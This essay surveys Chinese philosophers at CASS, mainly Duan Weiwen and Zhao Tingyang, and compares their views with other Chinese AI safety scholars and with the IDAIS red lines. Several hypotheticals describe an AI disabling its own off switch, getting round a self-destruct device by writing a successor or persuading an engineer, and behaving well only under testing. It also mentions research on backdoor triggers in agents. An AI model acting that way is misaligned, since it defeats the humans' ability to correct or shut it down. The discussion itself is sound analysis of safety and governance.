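# The CASS Institute of Philosophy in Chinese and international debates on AI safety

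## The Institute of Philosophy and the Chinese debate on AI risk

The Institute of Philosophy is part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the state academy for the social sciences and humanities. Two of its philosophers, Duan Weiwen and Zhao Tingyang, have written on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Duan works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, while Zhao works on subjects ranging from metaphysics to world politics.

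The institute's scholars write within a wider Chinese debate on AI risk that includes computer scientists, lawyers, company researchers and officials. Much of that debate concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general models and narrower systems in dangerous fields such as biology. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that reports on the field in English, counted technical papers on frontier AI safety with substantial Chinese authorship. It found nearly 15 a month in the half-year to May 2024, up from about six a month in the seven months before. The Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement from Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, and has since published two versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework.

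### CASS, CAS and the state

CASS dates from May 1977. It grew out of a Department of Philosophy and Social Sciences that had existed within the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) since 1955, according to *Chinese Academy of Social Sciences*, a profile on South-South Galaxy, a United Nations platform for developing countries. CAS kept the natural sciences. People confuse the two academies because their English names and abbreviations are so similar, as are the names of their universities. The confusion matters here because Zeng Yi, a scientist well known abroad for his warnings about AI, works at CAS, not CASS.

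CASS is a state body. The World Economic Forum's *Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS)* gives its affiliation as the State Council, China's cabinet, and South-South Galaxy describes it as a "national high-end think tank", the official Chinese label for institutions that advise on policy. Its leaders also hold Communist Party posts. Peng Jinhui, for example, is a vice-president of the academy and deputy secretary of its Party group. The state pays CASS philosophers, but their essays are their own work and not government policy.

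CASS is also a very large organisation, so it is rarely useful to attribute a single view to it. According to South-South Galaxy, it has 41 research institutes and 173 "nonphysical" research centres, which presumably means centres without premises or staff of their own. The institutes of philosophy and law belong to different academic divisions, philosophy with literature and law with social and political studies. Legal scholars, not the philosophers, wrote the draft AI law that circulates in English under CASS's name.

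### Philosophy of science and technology at the institute

AI is a small part of the Institute of Philosophy's work. Its scholars cover the whole discipline, and two of them, Zhang and Wang, surveyed the field in *Chinese Philosophy* (2024) for the World Humanities Report, an international project on the state of the humanities. Another fellow, Xia Chen, runs the editorial department for a journal of philosophical trends and a yearbook of Chinese philosophy, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Xia Chen*.

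The work on AI comes mainly from one specialism, the philosophy of science and technology. Hu Zhiqiang, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described the field in Zhao Yutong's (2026) newspaper article on the job market for philosophy graduates, *最会“吵架”的学生，成了就业市场的“香饽饽”？*. Hu said that it studies the aims, workings and social effects of science and technology, and their proper place in human life. His examples were how evidence confirms a scientific hypothesis, whether technology is merely a tool or a system with its own momentum, and whether enhancing the human nervous system is morally right. The second is close to the question that people now ask about AI.

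Chinese universities long taught the philosophy of technology as the "dialectics of nature", after an unfinished book by Friedrich Engels. Liu Baojie's *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China* traces seventy years of the field, about forty of them as an established discipline, from early translation of foreign theory through dialogue with philosophers abroad to recent attempts at a distinctively Chinese version. Philosophers in this tradition therefore come to AI with established questions about tools, labour and human nature, and with training in argument rather than machine learning.

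CASS also deals with AI ethics administratively, but the Institute of Philosophy has little visible role in that work. In July 2026 the academy inaugurated a committee for the ethics review of research and released trial rules on the use of AI in scholarship, as TMTPost reported in *中国社科院学术伦理审查委员会揭牌* (2026). On 8 November the committee and the academy's research bureau held a symposium on academic ethics in the age of AI. Economic Daily's *“人工智能时代的学术伦理”研讨会举办* (2026) lists the Institute of Sociology as organiser and six other institutes as co-organisers, including the Institute of Law but not the Institute of Philosophy. Philosophers may well have attended, but the reported speeches dealt with scholars' conduct when using AI and handling data, and with the ethics review of their projects, not with severe harm from AI systems themselves. The meeting is therefore not evidence that CASS as an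 institution has taken up the concerns of Duan or Zhao.

### Duan Weiwen and Zhao Tingyang

Duan took a bachelor's degree in physics at Central China Normal University, then a master's and a doctorate in the philosophy of science and technology at Renmin University of China in Beijing. The Berggruen Institute's *Weiwen Duan*, a biography from his 2020–2021 fellowship at its China centre, lists a book on the ethics of cyberspace from 2002 and one on the ethical foundations of "information civilisation" from 2020. From 2017 he led a major state-funded project, due to run until 2022, on the "intelligence revolution" and what technology may do to human beings. He has also been a visiting scholar at Oxford, the University of Pittsburgh and the Colorado School of Mines, and he joined the editorial boards of two English-language journals, one on information ethics and one on responsible innovation.

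For his fellowship, he proposed to lead a report on the ethics of facial recognition, drawing on China's own philosophical background and on what the country could learn from attitudes in other societies. The proposal, which gives a fair idea of how he works, concerned a technology already in use in Chinese streets and shops rather than hypothetical future machines.

Duan's current posts are less clear than most introductions of him imply. At the time of the fellowship he headed the institute's department of philosophy of science and technology (研究室, a research section within an institute, not a university department). He also directed a CASS centre for research on science, technology and society. Later listings omit both titles. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists him under a CASS Research and Promotion Center for Artificial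 Intelligence, without saying whether he runs it. That report was written for the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by China's internet regulator. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai on the ethics of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), gives only "CASS" beside his name in its list of expert advisers, which establishes that he was still at the academy in July 2026. Lists of contributors often give only one of a person's affiliations, so these omissions are weak evidence that he has left either post, but the headship and the directorship are safe to state only for 2020–2021.

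Zhao Tingyang is a research fellow at the institute. Readers abroad know him mostly for his political philosophy of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an ancient Chinese term that he reworked into a proposal for a world order that leaves nobody outside it. He came to AI from metaphysics and political theory. Other Chinese writers on AI ethics borrow from him. Yang and colleagues apply to AI his notion of an "ontological event", one large enough to change the structure of a civilisation and the way people exist.

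### One Chinese term for safety and security

The Chinese phrase for AI safety, 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*), complicates comparisons between these philosophers and researchers elsewhere because *anquan* means both safety and security.

The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI security and AI safety, which specialists writing in English distinguish. If a bank's chatbot gave out customers' account details in response to a stranger's cleverly worded request, these specialists would call it a security failure, because somebody attacked the system and the remedy is to keep attackers out. It would be a safety failure if the bank's engineers retrained the chatbot to stop steering customers toward expensive loans, and it behaved well in testing but went back to the old pattern once in service. If the same thing happened with a far more capable system, and people could no longer correct it or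 switch it off, it would be called loss of control.

Concordia AI distinguishes safety from security in much the same way. It defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the systems themselves from attack. Its survey excludes the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data security and the physical protection of computing sites. Where a Chinese text could mean either, Concordia AI uses the translation "AI safety/security". Some cases fall under both, such as a model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon or one that fails when given deliberately misleading input.

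Because *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", it can make two different programmes look like one. When Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke in early 2024 of ensuring AI safety, he included human control over AI, which matters to people worried about loss of control. In the same period, several Chinese industry associations set up committees on AI safety and security, and Concordia AI found that these worked mainly on content and data security. A count of Chinese bodies with *anquan* in their names would not distinguish those working on human control from those working on content and data security.

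The blurring of safety and security also appears in English. Zeng and colleagues write of "security vulnerabilities" and give as their first example insufficient interpretability, which means that people cannot adequately explain what goes on inside a model. An English-speaking researcher would normally call this a safety problem, and the wording probably reflects the Chinese word *anquan*, which covers both. They also report that recorded AI risk incidents worldwide rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. More than 60 per cent of those incidents fell under robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The rise is a reasonable measure of trouble with AI in general, but it provides very little evidence about whether machines are becoming harder to correct.

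### What an ethicist studies and what a safety researcher studies

Translation is one difficulty. Another is that Duan and Zhao do a different job from technical safety researchers, even when both are writing about loss of control.

In the case of the bank's chatbot, a technical researcher would want to reproduce the failure. They would run many trials, measure how often the old behaviour returns after retraining, change the training method and measure again, and perhaps look inside the model for a sign that distinguishes real change from good behaviour under test. Chinese laboratories do this kind of work. A group at Tianjin University built OpenEval, a set of tests that includes checks for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted hidden triggers in AI agents that shop on the web and found that the attacks often worked.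 The central problem in the field is value alignment, which means making a system act in accordance with human intentions and values. Such work produces measurements or methods that other laboratories can check.

An ethicist would ask who answers for the loans customers took out on bad advice, whether they knew they were dealing with a machine, and whether a bank should hand this sort of conversation to a machine. In China these questions fall under science and technology ethics (科技伦理), both an academic field and a system of official rules and review committees. Yang and colleagues divide the ethics of AI into a technical and a humanistic branch. In the technical branch, ethical demands depend on a system's setting, known faults such as bias and opacity, the system's level of ability, or the stages of its life from design to retirement. The humanistic branch covers how AI changes people's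 understanding of their own lives, who controls the data and computing power, who bears the burden of others' gains, and how responsibility shifts when people and machines act together. Yang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose driver must stay ready to take over. The driver becomes less alert as the car becomes more reliable, so better engineering can make the driver a weaker backup.

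That example is a good argument for having philosophers in the discussion, since a test of the car alone would miss the problem. Testing the car and driver together would catch it, and engineers do run such tests, but somebody first has to see that the driver belongs in the experiment. Critics on the technical side object that ethical principles do not make a machine do anything. Yang and colleagues partly concede this, calling ethics inherently weak compared with law because its principles are not binding. They describe three ways people have tried to strengthen it: turning principles into law, giving them institutional backing, and writing them into code.

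The two kinds of work also differ on which problems are hard. Yang and colleagues count value alignment, like privacy, among the issues that engineering can effectively ease or solve, and they reserve the "cannot be coded away" category for matters like justice and social divides. Technical researchers would probably find this too optimistic about alignment. It was the most popular direction in Concordia AI's collection of Chinese safety papers, which suggests that researchers do not consider it solved. Researchers who measure whether a model accepts correction, in turn, assume that somebody is entitled to correct it, and their experiments cannot establish who that is.

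This difference affects any comparison between institutions. In 2024, Concordia AI identified 11 key safety research groups, each with at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers about frontier AI safety. A philosopher who publishes books and essays instead of papers cannot meet this criterion, however much he has thought about loss of control, so his absence from the list is not evidence about the quality or influence of his work.

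### The other institutions in the debate

Three universities and one researcher also recur in this account. Tsinghua University has several technical groups, including Huang Minlie's, which works on conversational AI and foundation models, and another that tests image-reading models on adversarial images. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong works on alignment methods and on alignment as a social problem. Fudan University has a language-processing group that publishes on safety. Since July 2025 it has also housed the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which opened with support from the Shanghai government, according to the center's *About CGAIG*. Zeng Yi, of CAS and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, co-led the 2025 World Internet Conference report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and Duan was one of its listed experts and contributors.

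## What Duan Weiwen and Zhao Tingyang argue

Duan Weiwen and Zhao Tingyang both think that AI could do very serious harm and that countries will have to act together to prevent it. Duan begins with the systems people already use and asks how institutions should handle them. He treats extreme outcomes as one concern among many. Zhao is mainly concerned with a self-aware superintelligence, which nobody has built, and he asks what people should refuse to build.

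### Duan's case for proactive governance

Duan set out his view of generative AI in a short essay for the *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI Report* (2024). WFEO-CEIT, a committee of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, compiled the report's 29 essays with the Shenzhen Association for Science and Technology, and the contributors wrote in a personal capacity. The editors call Duan head of the Institute of Philosophy's section on the philosophy of technology, and his biographical note lists him as director of the CASS centre for science, technology and society. He therefore seems to have held both posts until at least January 2024, well after his Berggruen fellowship.

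Duan argues that AI governance has to address harm and unfairness. He attributes harm to misuse and to a lack of clarity about what values and goals AI development should serve. He attributes unfairness to some countries and groups collecting the benefits while others carry the risks or fall behind. His priorities are preventing major misuse, softening the shock to jobs and education, and restraining AI arms races. Among the dangers of misuse, he worries most about those that cut across fields, which people have tended to overlook. His example is AI combined with biotechnology, now that the tools and information are easier to get.

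Duan also asks how the world could make sure that humanity is able to press a "stop" button at a crucial moment. He concedes that the question has no direct answer yet and proposes four lines of work:

- Countries should build trust over the security of their networks and set up a global system of risk warnings.
- They should run several information networks in parallel and, when it becomes necessary, build a complete backup of civilisation's data, which he calls a "time machine".
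- They should find and train people with exceptional judgement and foresight.
- Researchers in sociology, anthropology, psychology and philosophy should study how people and machines behave together.

A warning alerts people that they should act, and a backup helps them recover afterwards, but neither would stop a machine. The proposals make more sense as ways to make a shutdown less disruptive. If a country's hospitals, banks and power grid all depended on one AI system, officials might hesitate to switch it off even with good evidence that it had gone wrong. They would hesitate less if a second network were ready to take over. Duan does not state this argument explicitly, and the two networks would need different designs, because they would share the same faults if they ran the same software.

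The rest of the essay is about development. Duan distinguishes "passive compensation", which means easing the problems he has listed, from "proactive improvement", which means extra international measures such as anticipating risks and teaching people in poorer regions about AI. Somewhat confusingly, he puts compensation policies under proactive improvement. For the Greater Bay Area, the cluster of cities around Hong Kong, Macao and Guangdong, he recommends trustworthy ways of sharing data, a joint plan for talent and industry, and a special AI zone to attract people from all over the world. The zone would both promote the industry and try out rules for it. A regulator who also has to attract companies has a reason to be lenient with them, but Duan sees no conflict between the two roles.

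### Structural risk and Duan's five remedies

Duan's *Deep-Seated Ethical Risks in Frontier Science and Technology and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2025) is more theoretical and covers the life sciences as well as AI. He argues that the ethical risks are structural because new technology transforms the "sociotechnical system", meaning the machines and the people, organisations, laws and habits around them.

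Suppose a hospital buys an accurate program for reading scans. Junior doctors get less practice, the hospital hires fewer radiologists, and after some years nobody on the night shift can tell when the program is wrong. This risk comes from how the hospital changed its training and staffing to rely on the program, and it can arise even if the program passed every test.

If an AI system keeps changing, people cannot settle its ethics once and for all. Duan therefore treats ethical norms and perceptions of risk as collective knowledge, made up of "provisional working assumptions" that the groups concerned keep updating. A hospital, for example, might require a doctor to check every scan. That rule assumes that doctors can still spot errors, and the hospital should revise it once they cannot.

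Duan also calls risk perception "systemic and malleable". It is systemic because what people fear depends on the whole system they live in, including what companies disclose and what regulators measure, and malleable because education or experience, for example, can change it. He adds that risk perception both shapes and enlarges the space for innovation, presumably because people who trust the safeguards will accept more experiments.

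He then proposes five remedies, all meant to work before the harm occurs:

- **Ethical boundaries for inquiry:** some research should not go ahead at all.
- **Ethical and legal thresholds:** other work may proceed only if it meets set conditions.
- **Open and comprehensive governance:** the process of making and revising rules should not belong to a closed group.
- **Public literacy in the ethics of science and technology:** people outside the field should be able to follow the arguments.
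- **Proportionality:** restrictions should match the size of the risk.

The thresholds are the hardest of these to put into practice. Duan does not say in the paper's abstract who would set them or on what evidence. A threshold for an AI model could be a score on a test of dangerous knowledge, an amount of computing power, or a record of accidents, and the choice would determine which projects went ahead. Under his account of norms, the relevant groups would set the thresholds together and revise them as they learned more, but this leaves open who counts as relevant. A company, its regulator and the people who live beside its laboratory could each give a different answer.

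If perceptions of risk can change, Duan's theory also needs a way to tell whether the public has learned about a risk or has merely been persuaded. A company that would gain from a loose threshold can try to convince people that the risk is small, and campaigners can exaggerate it for their own reasons. Open governance and public literacy are sensible defences, but they work only if outsiders can access the evidence.

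### Duan on general intelligence

In these writings Duan says little about value alignment, AI agents, loss of control or superintelligence. The "stop" button passage comes closest, but it is more about social preparation than about how a machine might escape control. Duan advised on Fudan University's superintelligence report, but that does not show which of its conclusions he shares.

Duan has written more directly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. His 2024 article on the road to AGI, *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建*, describes it as a goal that developers can keep getting closer to. He argues that large language models can reflect the structure of the world and give insight into human conduct. He sees them as both a mirror of human intelligence and a synthetic form of it, because they learn from human data and interact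 with people. He would rather philosophers ask how to make human intelligence more adaptable than keep worrying about whether AGI will harm people or confine human nature.

This is a reasonable thing to want from philosophers, who can do more about education than about model training. But it does not answer the worry, because people could become much more adaptable and still be unable to correct a system that had surpassed them.

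### Zhao's near-term worries

Zhao is far more concerned about the prospect. His essay on superintelligence appeared in English in 2018, translated by Jeff Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford. In *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, Ding lists four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, alienation between people, and AI weapons.

Zhao distinguishes the car paradox from the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The two differ because a bystander at the tram switch makes one choice in an emergency, whereas a carmaker has to choose a rule in advance for every car it sells. Customers also may not want a car that would sacrifice them.

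Ding notes that Zhao, discussing unemployment, faults Marx for failing to predict high technology. Zhao expects new jobs to replace the old ones, as happened after earlier technological revolutions. That extrapolation may fail if machines come to do most of the new jobs too. He is more troubled by the loss of work as an experience. People who no longer work would be left with entertainment, which he doubts can give a life much meaning.

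Zhao's worry about alienation draws on the Confucian view that people become human through their relations with others. He argues that if machines supplied every service, people would no longer need one another and would gradually lose interest in one another. For Zhao, this would be a loss of humanity itself.

He also fears that a small class will keep longer lives and higher intelligence for itself. He argues that people accept differences in wealth but might not accept a difference in the kind of life open to them. They could destroy one another fighting over it before any superintelligence could destroy them. Duan is also concerned about who benefits and who falls behind, but the outcome Zhao fears is much more violent.

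### Why Zhao fears self-awareness

Zhao (2019) argues in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger of AI lies in self-consciousness, not capacity. He regards a program that beats everyone at the board game Go, or a machine that outperforms doctors, as only a good tool, and holds that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful it is. In his view, a machine becomes dangerous when it can reflect on its own system and remake it with new rules, which it would be most capable of doing if it invented a language as flexible as human language. The danger would be greatest if the machine also learned human desires and values, which Zhao believes are the source of all hostility.

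Zhao does not expect computers to cross this line by getting faster. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, follows rules that somebody has given it. He compares it with a system of mathematics, which in his view produces no statements about itself until someone like the logician Kurt Gödel constructs them. He thinks scientists would have to build the capacity for self-reflection into the machine.

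The comparison is weak. Gödel found self-reference inside ordinary arithmetic by using numbers to stand for statements, without adding anything to the system. Programmers have long written programs that read and alter their own code. Such a program can change its own rules, whether or not it is aware of itself.

Some of Zhao's supporting examples are also out of date. He thought a machine asked for the last digit of pi would calculate forever unless people had given it the answer beforehand. Current language models give the correct answer, that there is no last digit. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, which is hard to reconcile with his view that they compute without creating.

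A more serious objection is that a machine may not need self-awareness to be dangerous. Suppose engineers tell a capable program to keep a factory running at all costs. It might disable its own off switch simply because the factory would stop without it. To do this, the program would need a goal and a fairly good model of its surroundings, but not an inner life. Zhao could answer that a program able to plan around its own shutdown already reflects on itself in the sense that matters. That would preserve his claim, but it would also mean that self-awareness is much more ordinary, and much closer to being achieved, than he suggests.

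Zhao also rejects the hope that engineers can make a superintelligence safe by giving it human values. People disagree about values, so the machine would side with some of them against others. Emotions and values might also make it more quarrelsome, as they do people. A free, self-aware machine would have no reason to keep a moral code that served only human interests. He thinks it would probably delete the code, much as a person removes a computer virus. He concludes that people should hope for a mind with no desires, which he likens to the Buddha's.

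Zhao's argument against value alignment assumes that a machine would delete its moral code to gain more freedom, so the machine must already want freedom. Yet he describes the safe alternative as a machine that wants nothing. Such a machine would have no motive to delete the code, or to do anything else.

### Three conditions for a safe superintelligence

Ding reports three conditions that Zhao thinks superintelligence must meet: unlimited energy, a self-destruct device and a new world politics.

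The energy condition is meant to keep people and machines from competing for the means of survival. Zhao is thinking of very efficient solar power or stable nuclear fusion. Either would remove one cause of conflict, but machines would still need land, minerals and computer chips, and people could still be in a machine's way for reasons unrelated to supplies. Zhao's own account of human conflict supports this objection. He traces conflict to desire as well as scarcity, and points out that power and status are worth having only because most people lack them, which abundant energy would not change. He would probably reply that a machine without desires would not compete for power, but that reply raises the earlier difficulty about a mind that wants nothing.

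The self-destruct device would go off if the AI tried to modify or delete its own programming or the device. Zhao calls it a Gödelian detonator. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a machine can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from them. Zhao imagines a device with a similar structure, which the AI could not resolve even if it could reflect on itself. He admits that this is a philosopher's fancy and that scientists would have to determine whether it can be built.

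A system able to foresee the device would have ways around it. It could leave its own code alone and write a successor with the same aims and no detonator, or persuade an engineer to remove the device. Neither method requires it to prove an unprovable statement. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book, Zhou describes another possibility that Zhao himself raises. An AI with its own universal language could reinterpret and redefine every program system. It might then keep each line of the original code but change what the lines do.

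Zhao accepts much of this. He writes that a self-reflective AI might crack any program that people design. He also considers a case in which people have come to depend completely on an AI, which then malfunctions and insists on destroying itself, so that the safety device brings down civilisation. Duan's parallel networks and backups would help here, although he proposed them for other reasons. Zhao concludes that only a ban on all-powerful, self-reflective AI would be fully safe. The detonator is a second-best measure in case somebody builds such an AI anyway.

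Yang Qingfeng (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reports that the proposer of the "Gödel bomb" has abandoned it. He does not name the proposer in his abstract, but the idea closely resembles Zhao's. Yang suggests instead that a superintelligence's highest principle should be to treat humans as ends, and that it should shut itself down on command without arguing or copying itself. This is the kind of moral code that Zhao expects a superintelligence to delete. Fudan University (2026) published endorsements of Yang's book on superintelligence, including a friendly one from Zhao, who added that every strategy has shortcomings and may not work.

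### Tianxia as a limit on technology

Zhao ends with politics because a ban needs someone to enforce it. His argument resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries can each build a dangerous AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3. If both build, each gets 2. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and get 2 when they could have had 3. In Zhao's terms, individual rationality does not add up to collective rationality.

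Zhao's remedy is *tianxia*, a world system with a constitution and the power to restrict dangerous technology. It has three principles. "Global internalization" makes the whole world one political unit, so that no country can shift its burdens onto outsiders. "Relational rationality" puts reducing mutual harm ahead of maximising one's own gain. In the example, building always lowers the other country's payoff by 2, so a country that reasoned this way would choose not to build. "Confucian improvement" requires that when one person becomes better off, everybody does. This is stricter than the economists' Pareto improvement, in which someone gains and nobody loses. A medicine that helped 99 people and left the hundredth as he was would therefore not count as a Confucian improvement.

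Zhao's system would be hard to establish. A country that adopted relational rationality alone would hold back while its rival kept building, and would end up with a payoff of 1. Countries would have to join more or less together, which requires the cooperation whose absence Zhao is trying to explain. A world authority able to halt research anywhere would also hold great power over technology, and Zhao warns elsewhere about the danger of combining power and technology. He can reply that the three principles would bind the authority too. He can also fairly say that he is describing what safety would require and has never claimed that it is close. But if superintelligence comes before tianxia, his theory offers little in the meantime except restraint.

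### Releasing a powerful open model

The differences between the two philosophers are easier to see in a decision a company might face. Suppose it has trained a model that can help a competent biologist fix failed experiments, including dangerous ones, and must decide whether to publish the model's weights. If it published them, anyone could run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company could never recall it.

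Duan's principles offer reasons both for and against publishing the model's weights. Open weights would help universities and companies in poorer countries, which he does not want left behind. But the model also combines AI with biotechnology, a combination he identifies as a neglected danger. His theory of provisional norms probably favours a gradual release, first to a few laboratories and then more widely, because people could observe the effects and revise the rules. Publishing the weights would remove that option. His approach therefore seems to need stricter thresholds for irreversible steps, though Duan does not draw this conclusion himself.

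Zhao would first ask whether the model can reflect on itself. If it can, the company should not have built it, and publishing the weights would make matters worse, since any user could try to remove a detonator. His theory of self-awareness implies that a model without this ability is only a tool. But he also draws on the idea of *shengsheng* (continuing and flourishing life) in the ancient *Book of Changes* to argue that people should not develop technology capable of destroying humanity or civilisation. A model that helped someone make a sufficiently deadly virus could fall under that prohibition even if it had no self-awareness. The *shengsheng* principle is the better guide here, and it does not depend on his doubtful claims about Turing machines.

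If releasing a model would bring benefits worth 1,000 units and a catastrophe would do a million units of harm, one version of Duan's proportionality would require release whenever the chance of catastrophe is below one in 1,000. An evaluator who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would therefore approve the release, while one who puts it at one in 100 would not. Zhao would refuse to make this trade when the survival of humanity is at stake. But almost any advance in biology carries some minute chance of disaster, and he presumably would not want to ban virology textbooks. He would therefore need a threshold as much as Duan does, and would have to say who gets to estimate the chance.

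## How their positions compare with Tsinghua, Peking University, Fudan and Zeng Yi

Duan and Zhao leave open who should judge whether an AI system is too dangerous to build or release. Several scholars elsewhere in China have proposed answers, often in joint statements that they then took to officials. The table compares the risk each scholar stresses, the remedy each supports, and how that remedy might reach policymakers.

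| Scholar | Main risk | Remedy | Route to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan Weiwen, CASS | Misuse, unfairness | Thresholds, warnings, backups | Essays, expert lists |
| Zhao Tingyang, CASS | Self-aware superintelligence | A ban under a world system | Books and essays |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | Loss of control | Adaptable rules, work through the UN | Advice to the State Council |
| Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua | Misuse soonest, loss of control later | Red lines, tests before release | Joint statements, meetings with officials |
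| Yang Yaodong, Peking University | Misuse and loss of control | Alignment research, red lines | Joint statements |
| Zhang Ping, Peking University | Harm with no clear culprit | Liability rules, risk prevention | Advice on Fudan's report |
| Yang Qingfeng, Fudan | A change in human existence itself | Contracts between people and machines | Reports launched at Shanghai conferences |
| Zeng Yi, CAS | Human extinction | Red lines, a UN-centred framework | UN bodies, a national committee |

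### Misuse, loss of control and extinction

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. In a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, translated by the newsletter Pekingnology, he divided AI risk into misuse, loss of control and effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He particularly wants to avoid a model that keeps improving itself without human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it might become.

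Most of Duan's structural risks are effects on society, which Xue thinks are only starting to appear. The two men nearly agree about AI's effects on people's minds. Xue accepts that people may let AI think for them, but he believes those who master the tools will stay curious and creative. Duan's call to make human intelligence more adaptable is based on much the same hope.

Andrew Yao is blunter. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and heads Tsinghua's College of AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes his warning to a Shanghai conference in 2024: "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, 2026) lists the three main risks he was naming by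 July 2026: misuse, long-horizon loss of control and "cognitive erosion", presumably a weakening of people's ability to think for themselves.

In April 2026, however, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, signed a statement in London that put cyberattacks first. The institute published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories expected that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They placed biological misuse close behind and mentioned loss of control among more distant risks.

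The London signatories ranked dangers by how soon they expected them, while Xue seems to rank them by how bad they could be, so I don't think anyone has changed sides.

 Duan's worry about AI combined with biotechnology fits the London ranking well.

Zeng Yi's central concern is human extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes his July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, where he said that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people. It also quotes a 2024 interview in which he said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns to halt superintelligence development, collected these quotations to show that China might cooperate. The selection is therefore partial, but Zeng has held this position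 for years.

Zeng and Zhao fear a similar outcome for different reasons. Zhao thinks the danger begins when a machine becomes self-aware. Zeng's comparison requires only that the machine be far more intelligent than people and unconcerned about them, much as builders can pour concrete over an ants' nest without hating ants. Zeng therefore avoids relying on self-awareness, the weakest part of Zhao's argument, but still has to explain what goal the machine would be pursuing.

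Yang Qingfeng of Fudan thinks the usual classifications of risk are incomplete. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the English version of Fudan's superintelligence report, objects to three common assumptions: that AI develops continuously, that it comes in levels, and that it is a tool. It calls the danger of superintelligence "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's theory of the shared "spheres" in which people live. On this view, AI becomes part of people's surroundings, and the risk comes from tensions within those surroundings. The idea fits a hospital that can no longer work without its software much better than it fits a cyberattack.

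In a footnote to the same report, Zhang Ping, a legal scholar at Peking University, raises the narrower problem of who is liable when several AI agents cause harm together. Suppose a customer's shopping agent, a shop's sales agent and a bank's payment agent jointly place a ruinous order. Each company can blame the other two, and a court may find no single faulty decision.

### The Beijing red lines

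Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with two prominent foreign computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The meetings bring Chinese and foreign experts together to discuss extreme risks. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines, which IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

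- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** no system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create another of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
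- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

These red lines concern what a system does or can do, so nobody has to decide whether it is self-aware. A factory program that disabled its own off switch would arguably be seeking power, even if it was not self-aware. The ban on creating new systems would also forbid a machine to write a successor without Zhao's detonator. But the red lines are only rules, and Zhao's device was meant to work when a machine had stopped obeying rules.

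Words like "unduly" and "substantially" also need thresholds, so Duan's question of who sets them arises again. The Beijing signatories would require developers to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would stay within the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Countries whose rules fell below an internationally audited standard would lose access to global markets.

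A developer has an interest in passing its own test. The London signatories of 2026 wanted governments to build their own capacity to evaluate models, so that the important judgements about biological risk would not be left to developers alone. They also wanted a legal agreement on when a model's cyber abilities should trigger testing and a delay in release. They thought delay was especially important for open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

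The London statement recommends research on removing dangerous material from the training data of open models that could help with biological weapons. The signatories expected this to slow but not stop the spread of such abilities. They would restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities to vetted users until better defences exist. Duan's provisional norms suggest a similar gradual release.

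The Beijing statement also calls on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that Zhang Ya-Qin had called for heavy investment in safety research at the first dialogue. The target would need a strict definition of safety, particularly in China, where a company might count its spending on censoring chatbots as spending on *anquan*.

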